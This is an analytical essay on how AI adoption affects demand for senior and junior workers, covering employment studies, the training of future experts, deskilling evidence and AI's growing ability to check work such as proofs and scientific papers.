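Most recent studies compare senior workers with junior ones. These comparisons are easy to misread because a drop in the junior share can mean either that a firm wanted more senior workers or that it wanted fewer workers overall. In a firm with 60 seniors and 40 juniors, the junior share falls from 40 percent to a third if the firm hires 20 more seniors, but also if it hires nobody and ten juniors leave.

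### AI adopters in 41 countries

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI, then compared the foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar control affiliates.

Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so a simple comparison could mistake growth that led to adoption for growth that resulted from it. Chandar and Klein Teeselink therefore use an instrumental variable, as the Google Translate study did. They reason that a subsidiary in Brazil that adopts AI because the wider company has done so is less likely to be reacting to its own prospects. The method would still mislead if the adopting companies were also making other worldwide changes, such as moving senior work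 abroad.

Juniors became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. Junior employment fell, but by less than senior employment rose. Senior employment also shifted towards occupations with high AI exposure, while the estimates for juniors suggest a shift away from them. The evidence that total employment grew is weaker, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink call it suggestive.

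*AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, says that over five years, senior employment at firms that adopted AI rose 6.7 percent, junior employment fell 3 percent, and the junior share of employment fell 1.9 percentage points. These figures are consistent if juniors were about 28 percent of staff at the start. Total employment would then have grown by about 4 percent, and senior growth would account for roughly two thirds of the fall in the junior share. Junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitised economies.

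This is the best evidence so far that firms employ more experienced people after adopting AI. But an event study compares adopters with other firms, and adopters can gain seniors by hiring them from those firms. If an adopter and a comparison firm each employ 100 seniors and three move from the comparison firm to the adopter, the adopter has 103 and the comparison firm has 97. That is a gap of about 6 percent, although the two firms together still employ 200.

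### Growth of the firm or a change in tasks

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use a model to separate two reasons why demand for a group of workers can change. If AI makes the whole firm more productive, the firm can expand and need more of everyone. AI also changes which tasks each group performs. For small changes, this is roughly

change in demand for a group = firm-wide productivity effect + task effect for that group

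With Bloomberg's figures, a productivity effect of 2 percent would leave a task effect of +4.7 percent for seniors and −5 percent for juniors, which would mean that firms were giving seniors more to do. A productivity effect of 6.7 percent would leave a task effect of zero for seniors and −9.7 percent for juniors. Seniors would then gain only from the firm's growth, and AI would have created no particular need for them.

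The employment figures alone can't distinguish these cases, because they are consistent with any productivity effect. The model provides suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains, which is closer to the case where tasks shift towards seniors and so lends some support to Shipper's view. But the senior task effect covers all the work that senior workers do more of, including work that juniors used to do, so review may be only a small part of it.

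*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar balance, using firms' historical ties to universities as an instrument. AI lowered demand for workers in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted it became more productive and hired more, so overall employment changed little. Demand fell less in occupations where AI could do only a few of the tasks, since workers could shift their effort to the others. This resembles the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model.

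### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The study divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 jobs young people held in the exposed occupations at the start, they had 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations. In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

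Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The older workers matter more for Shipper's claim, because if AI had greatly increased demand for experienced reviewers, their numbers should have grown faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 0.1 percentage points for workers aged 35 to 40, 3.1 points for those aged 41 to 49 and −0.9 points for those over 50. None of these is distinguishable from zero. The uncertainty range for the middle group is about −3 to +9 points, so a moderate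 gain is possible but not established.

Data on how people use AI are more favorable to experienced workers. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models as automating, when the user hands over a task, or complementary, when the user works on it with the model. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use in their occupation, and this effect shrank steadily with age. Each standard deviation of additional complementary use was associated with growth that was 2.4 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49 and 1.5 points higher for those over 50. One would expect these workers to benefit if AI makes judgment more valuable, though their gains are small.

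### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. For example, a new law graduate knows what a statute says, but a partner also knows from experience which clause the other side is likely to dispute.

To test this, they scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score relies mainly on the formal education a job requires, and the tacit score on required work experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

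The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which is unsurprising because the score is based mainly on education. The result for tacit knowledge remains significant, but that score also counts mechanical knowledge, so a growing trade with little use for AI could contribute to the result. The finding shows that experience has become more common in some occupations, and AI is only one possible reason.

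### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The table shows how the estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds changes after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so it starts from 17.9 percentage points instead of the 19 percent above.

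| Accounting for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, employers had a reason unrelated to AI to avoid them, and the smaller figure is better. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data because graduates make up at most 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

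Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has fallen about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked, so a simple return to normal is an unlikely explanation.

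A more serious concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey's estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19 percent figure is therefore more credible for office work in business than for the economy as a whole.

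### Hiring after firms adopt AI

Studies of individual firms give better evidence of AI's effect. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* covers 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38 percent of American programmers. Some firms bought Copilot because of a contract review. They had set the review dates in advance, so the timing was unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after adopting Copilot, these firms were hiring 29 percent fewer technical staff each quarter.

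Most of the drop in hiring was in junior roles that consist largely of coding. Demand shifted towards experienced people and towards jobs that combine some coding with design. Neither departures nor total technical headcount changed measurably. If departures stay the same, lower hiring must eventually reduce headcount, but this can take a while to show, because a firm that usually hires four people a quarter for every 100 it employs would still hire about three.

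*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) studies AI agents using 34.8 million job postings from American public companies. It infers each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price followed their weekly use. In the six months after Anthropic released a more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code 2.0, postings grew 4.7 percent less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was mainly in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant change in senior ones. Share prices are an indirect measure, because investors may expect agents to take a company's customers, and such a company would cut hiring even if it never used agents itself.

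In Denmark, firms that started using AI in 2023 have also hired less. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to firms that did not adopt AI, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. It was 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others.

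The Danish decline came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. This may help explain why Chandar and Klein Teeselink, who studied affiliates of multinational companies, found growth. The decline is also consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that chatbots had barely affected Danish workers' pay or hours, because their records ended in December 2024 and the firms that shrank were too small to noticeably affect national employment.

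*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes two other studies that disagree about whether juniors have done worse than seniors. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that adopted AI, mainly because of slower hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that something else started it.

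*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites further studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. Some of the conflict between findings may arise because some studies use job postings and others use employment records. A posting shows only a firm's stated intention to hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

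### Firms that report little change

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years.

For the following three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. If prices fell in line with productivity, the price elasticity of demand would be just under 0.6, well below the break-even point of 1. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Both forecasts are guesses, and they cover all staff, not only experts.

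Some studies of firms that adopt AI are more positive. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, which uses data on European firms, found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent in the short run without changing employment, and that workers at adopting firms earned more. Hale (2026) reports in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* that employment at the heaviest users of AI rose by around 10 percent in their first two years.

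Hale's figure is weak evidence of cause, since expanding companies may adopt AI sooner. In the Copilot study, for example, early adopters were already larger and hiring more people before Copilot existed.

### The missing hires of November 2026

In late November, RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 percent fewer, than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

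The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer workers, not from dismissals. They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A trend line drawn through 2019 would show a shortfall after any lasting change in the economy, whatever caused it.

In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it barely changed elsewhere. Such a modest fall would not keep senior vacancies from falling if total hiring dropped. For example, if the entry-level share fell by 8 percent, from 20 to 18.4 percent of an industry's postings, and total postings fell by 10 percent, entry-level postings would fall by 17 percent and more senior postings by 8 percent.

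### Demand for reviewers or fewer junior hires

A firm that wants more reviewers and one that has merely stopped hiring juniors will both end up with an older workforce, but they should differ in how they treat experienced workers.

| Measure for experienced workers | If firms want more reviewers | If firms only hire fewer juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Number employed across the economy | Rises, if enough are available | Stays about the same |
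| Time needed to fill a vacancy | Lengthens | Stays about the same |
| Pay offered to new recruits | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Hours spent on review | Rise | May rise or fall |

A shortage of workers can show up as longer times to fill vacancies, even when employment can't grow. In the Copilot study, adoption had no effect on the time needed to fill technical vacancies overall, which gives no sign that firms are struggling to find experts. However, shorter searches for juniors could have offset longer ones for seniors.

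The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay by age or AI exposure. Among people who stayed with their employer, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for older recruits, however, grew modestly faster in exposed jobs than in others. A shortage of experienced workers would show up first in starting pay, because a firm has to offer more to attract new people before it has to raise everyone's salary.

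It could also mean that firms have become choosier and now hire only the best-paid candidates. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what senior people earn in the most exposed occupations, so their total pay could have risen more. Bonin and colleagues found that AI adoption had no effect on wages in Denmark. The higher pay in the European study is an average across workers at firms that adopted AI, so it doesn't show whether the most experienced workers gained.

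Job titles make these comparisons less certain. IrishCentral, a news site, reports figures from the consultancy PwC on 2.4 million US entry-level roles. Entry-level roles that require skills traditionally expected of senior staff, such as strategic decision-making, have grown 35 percent since 2019, while other entry-level roles have fallen 10 percent. If some firms give such a job a senior title and others call it entry-level, the same recruit could be counted as either senior or junior. Classifying workers by age avoids this problem, but it counts a 45-year-old who has just changed careers as experienced.

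None of these records measures hours spent on review. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) listed how workers' tasks had changed after AI adoption as an open question. An engineer who has switched from writing code all day to reviewing it all day has the same title and probably the same salary. Payroll records look the same for a senior who instead uses AI to write what a junior would have written.

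Researchers could link payroll records to logs from the tools people work with. He and colleagues had such logs, but for only one software company. With logs from many firms, researchers could test whether firms where review grew most later hired more senior staff, or raised their pay, compared with otherwise similar firms where it grew least.

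## Whether enough new experts are being trained

Today's experts learned their trade as juniors, largely by doing routine work that AI can now do. If firms keep hiring fewer young people, fewer experts will be available to review AI's work in the 2030s, however much employers are willing to pay.

### A shortage that takes years to appear

Newly trained people add to a profession's stock of experts, while retirement and lost skill reduce it. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts who each work for 25 years after qualifying, so 40 retire every year. Firms hire 40 juniors a year to replace them, and training takes eight years. Then AI takes over much of the juniors' work, and firms cut hiring to 20 a year. The table assumes that nobody drops out and that employers always spend the same total amount on experts.

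| Years after the cut | Juniors in training | Experts | Experts' pay (was 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 240 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 8 | 160 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 15 | 160 | 860 | 116 |
| 20 | 160 | 760 | 132 |
| 33 | 160 | 500 | 200 |

The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because juniors hired before the cut are still qualifying. It then falls by 20 a year. Reversing the cut would also take eight years to have an effect. If firms went back to hiring 40 juniors in year 15, the number of experts would still fall to 700 by year 23. The measured fall in young workers' employment began only in late 2022, so on this timetable it would not have affected the supply of experts yet.

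By year 20, experts earn about a third more, although employers' total spending on them hasn't risen. Pay for experienced workers can therefore rise because there are too few new experts, as well as because firms want more review. But a profession can shrink without a shortage. If AI lets 500 experts do everything clients will pay for, halving junior hiring is about right and pay doesn't have to rise.

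### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues, who developed the cost-to-verify model, use the name "missing junior loop" for the loss of training that follows when firms automate entry-level work. In slightly simplified notation, they model the yearly change in a society's stock of experience as

k × E^g × (W + f × P)^(1−g) − d × S

E, W and P are the time spent on education, routine work and simulated practice. People learn a fraction f as much from an hour of simulation as from an hour of real work. S is the existing stock of experience, d is the share of it lost each year, and k is a constant. The exponent g is high in fields people learn mostly from theory, such as theoretical physics, and low in fields they learn mostly by doing, such as running a business.

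This formula multiplies education by practice, so more of one is often a poor replacement for the other. Suppose AI removes 80 percent of juniors' routine work. If g is 0.3, new experience forms at about a third of its old rate, and juniors would need 43 times as much education to make up the difference. If g is 0.7, it forms at 62 percent of its old rate, and they would need only twice as much.

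Catalini and colleagues also argue that juniors who work beside an expert learn what to ignore by seeing which few facts in a case the expert looks at. These juniors come across unusual cases that help them judge when AI is likely to be wrong.

The formula gives every hour of routine work equal training value, which is doubtful. A junior lawyer probably learns a lot from the first 20 leases and very little from the next 200. If AI took over only the repetition, the profession would lose much less training than the formula implies.

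### The codifier's curse

The missing junior loop reduces the number of future experts. Today's experts face what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse, in which correcting AI's mistakes reduces the work that only they can do. Clients pay experts largely for unusual cases that AI gets wrong. When an expert corrects one and the system records the correction, the case becomes a training example for the next model. Something close to this is happening at Canada's Translation Bureau, which trained its translation tool on its own archive and now plans to shrink.

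In the model, the knowledge captured this way grows in proportion to the time experts spend on such work. A large increase in review would therefore speed up the automation of review. Assuming proportional growth probably overstates the effect, since an AI system learns little from the hundredth correction of the same mistake. New laws, products and diseases also keep producing cases that existing records don't cover.

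The two mechanisms push experts' pay in opposite directions, because one makes experts scarcer and the other makes them less necessary. Catalini and colleagues fear that AI will be able to do more of the work just as people become less able to check it. That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the work, even if experts' pay hardly changed.

### Who pays for an apprenticeship

The economist Gary Becker identified why firms are reluctant to pay for general training: a competitor can hire the worker afterwards. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains how junior work used to solve this problem. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and so recover the cost of training before the associate left. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

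Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Juniors can't afford to buy training, so they work in exchange for it. AI raises the floor, the output a junior must exceed to be more useful than AI alone. It can also raise the ceiling, the output of a fully trained person using AI. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor, training is certain to remain at least as profitable for the firm as before AI.

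A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works for no reward except training and can leave at any time with the skills learned so far. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the junior stays only if current output is worth no more than the final output, discounted for the remaining wait. The best the firm can do is let the junior's output grow by 10 percent a year until training ends. If training lasts T years, the junior's work is worth this much to the firm at the start:

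T × e^(−0.1T) × final yearly output

The firm gains most when training lasts ten years and the junior starts at 1/e, or 37 percent, of final output. An AI that produces less than this changes nothing. If AI produces half as much as a trained person, the junior must start at that level and training shrinks to about seven years, but the firm's gain falls only from 3.7 to 3.5 years' worth of final output. If AI produces five sixths as much, training lasts less than two years and the gain drops to 1.5. A firm may therefore lose little for a long time as AI automates junior work, and then a few more improvements may make training no longer worthwhile.

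A higher ceiling has the opposite effect, because a trained person is worth more and has more to learn. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that the outcome depends on whether the floor or the ceiling rises faster. If the floor rises faster, trainees could repay the firm by accepting lower pay later, or governments could subsidise training. Both options are expensive, so Rayo prefers that universities teach broad principles that let graduates start above AI's level.

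*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) argues that a free market automates too much entry-level work because part of the harm falls on future generations. In Ide's rough calculation, automating 5 percent of that work lowers annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by 0.35 points. At 30 percent, the slower growth would cancel out a one-off productivity gain of 7 percent within 20 years. The calculation assumes that workers learn from every entry-level task. It also leaves out AI's own contribution to innovation, which is a large omission now that AI produces new mathematics.

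### Learning with AI's help

Juniors who still have jobs may learn less from the work if AI does the difficult parts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

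The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which reviewers of AI-written code need to do. Participants without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably helped. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

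Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
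| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts learned nearly as much as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, and they took the quiz right after the tasks. The trial therefore shows that AI can weaken short-term learning of a new tool, but it doesn't show how a junior's judgment develops over several years. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

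A larger school trial supports the same conclusion. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics, some of them with a basic GPT-4 tutor. Students with the tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam where no one had the tutor. An employer who judged them by their practice work would have thought they were learning faster.

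### Endoscopists working without AI

AI might also erode skills that experts already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to flag suspicious growths. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

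The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall, although the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

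Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
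|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI, and the uncertainty ranges exclude a relative fall as large as the Polish one. But the inexperienced doctors didn't clearly keep their gains. Their apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 percent disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination, because the three with the lowest initial detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection rates in examinations without AI.

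*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for it.

### Fewer computing students

Students may be turning away from computing before firms can train them. In fall 2026, US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges and 12.3 percent at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 10.4 percent. The preliminary figures also show that total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly and that enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2 percent at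 four-year colleges.

Four-year enrolment in computing had already fallen by 8.1 percent in 2025, to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Together, the two falls come to almost a fifth, and they follow a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer-science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, which is still almost twice as many as in 2015.

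The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the decline in technology subjects to uncertainty about AI, but enrolment counts can't show why students chose something else. For now, the decline probably has little effect on the supply of experts, since firms are offering fewer junior jobs anyway. It would matter if firms wanted more juniors again around 2030, when this year's new students graduate.

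### Other ways to train an expert

The same technology could make training faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. Unlike people who have AI write their code, these learners did the work themselves. The result doesn't show whether the method would work as well for legal or engineering judgment.

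Simulators can replace practice that automation has removed. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) points to nuclear power, where US rules require licensed operators to train regularly in simulators because daily work rarely exercises their emergency skills. Bainbridge's argument implies that this kind of investment is needed. Nuclear plants make it partly because regulators require it, but no such rule requires software companies to train their junior staff.

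Faster training also can't replace people whom firms never hire. In the example at the start of this section, cutting training from eight years to five would let each person work as an expert for 28 years instead of 25. With 20 new juniors a year, the profession would eventually have 560 experts instead of 500, still far below the original 1,000.

Firms could instead keep hiring juniors and have them learn by reviewing AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines such a career in call centres, where an employee starts as a voice agent and moves up to handling difficult cases, then evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this training or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

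There is little evidence that employers are paying to train new experts. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* describes one software workplace where juniors start with small tasks chosen for their teaching value, then move to larger ones in which they must define the problem and consult senior colleagues. PwC finds that more entry-level jobs now call for senior skills, but this may not be a sign that such training is spreading, because employers who advertise for judgment may be hoping to hire people who have already learned it elsewhere.

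## What happens when AI can also do the checking

Shipper's experts stay busy because somebody has to judge what AI produces. If AI can do that too, more output won't necessarily mean more work for people. The software company that let AI approve some of its code changes has already automated part of its checking. How much more checking can be automated depends on how well machines can tell good work from bad, which is easiest in mathematics.

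### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A program then checks each step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, and nobody has to read the proof to be sure.

Automated checking can replace a lot of expert reading. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By October, OpenAI was publishing major proofs together with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

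But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, Lean gives 0 for 3 − 5, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless formal statement may therefore be much easier to prove than the original problem, and Lean will still accept a correct proof of it. An expert has to compare the statement and its definitions with the intended problem, though this usually takes far less reading than checking a long proof.

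A checked proof may still need explaining. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians always valued proofs mainly as a sign of understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) shares a report in which a British academy expects people to remain essential for choosing questions, assessing AI's results and putting discoveries to use.

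Some mathematicians think there will be more of this work than people can do. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) expects even the best researchers to struggle to keep up with AI's new ideas. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, Loh (2026) predicted a shortage of people in every industry in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*. Both argue that more people will be needed, but universities and governments would have to pay for the extra mathematicians. AI may also do some of the explaining. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) wants mathematicians to use AI tools to sustain human understanding, which could let each of them explain more results.

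Most expert work has no equivalent of Lean. A lawyer can't write down in formal logic everything that makes a contract suit a client, so an AI that checks contracts has to use judgment and may get it wrong.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI and human reviewers. It covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which human experts had already reviewed for the journals. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the figures and code where available. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms for whether they were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

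On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the problems they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

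The comparison partly favours AI because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. If the combined score is the share of criticisms that passed all three tests, a typical GPT-5.2 review had about 2.5 good criticisms, while a human review of average length with the top human score would have had about 4.2.

The AI reviewers also raised similar issues much more often than the human reviewers did (21.0 percent overlap versus 3.1 percent). The five-criticism limit may explain some of this, since it pushes every model towards the most obvious problems. But the three models came from different companies, so a journal can't assume that a second company's model will provide an independent review.

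Shared blind spots matter because adding checkers helps only if they miss different mistakes. Suppose papers contain 1,000 serious mistakes and each checker misses 300 of them. The middle column of the table assumes that checkers miss mistakes independently. The last column assumes that every AI model misses the same 200 mistakes, and that each model independently misses an eighth of the other 800.

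| Number of checkers | Mistakes missed, if independent | Mistakes missed, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 213 |
| 3 | 27 | 202 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 |

Adding AI checkers beyond the second barely helps. A human reviewer who misses 30 percent of mistakes, independently of what the AI checkers miss, would reduce the 202 mistakes that three AI checkers miss to about 60. This is a good reason to keep one human reviewer, but may not be a reason to keep three. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, ask whether journals would still need additional reviewers if machines verified the details and one expert judged a paper's significance. If journals went from three human reviewers per paper to one, submissions would have to triple to keep reviewers as busy as they are now.

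Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them. They found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from three of these weaknesses: not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long documents, and exaggerating minor problems. Newer models may handle long documents better, but a subfield's unwritten conventions could be harder to learn.

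In some fields, human review is a low standard for AI to meet. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. AI already writes some reviews. The AI conference AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 main-track submissions for 2026. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews at another conference, ICLR, without human help.

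### Judging research that nobody has done yet

A reviewer can look for mistakes in a finished paper. Judging which of two proposals is worth pursuing is harder, because there are no results to examine. Shipper expects this kind of judgment, which is curation, to become more valuable.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI judges proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. Almost all the other models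 were close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing.

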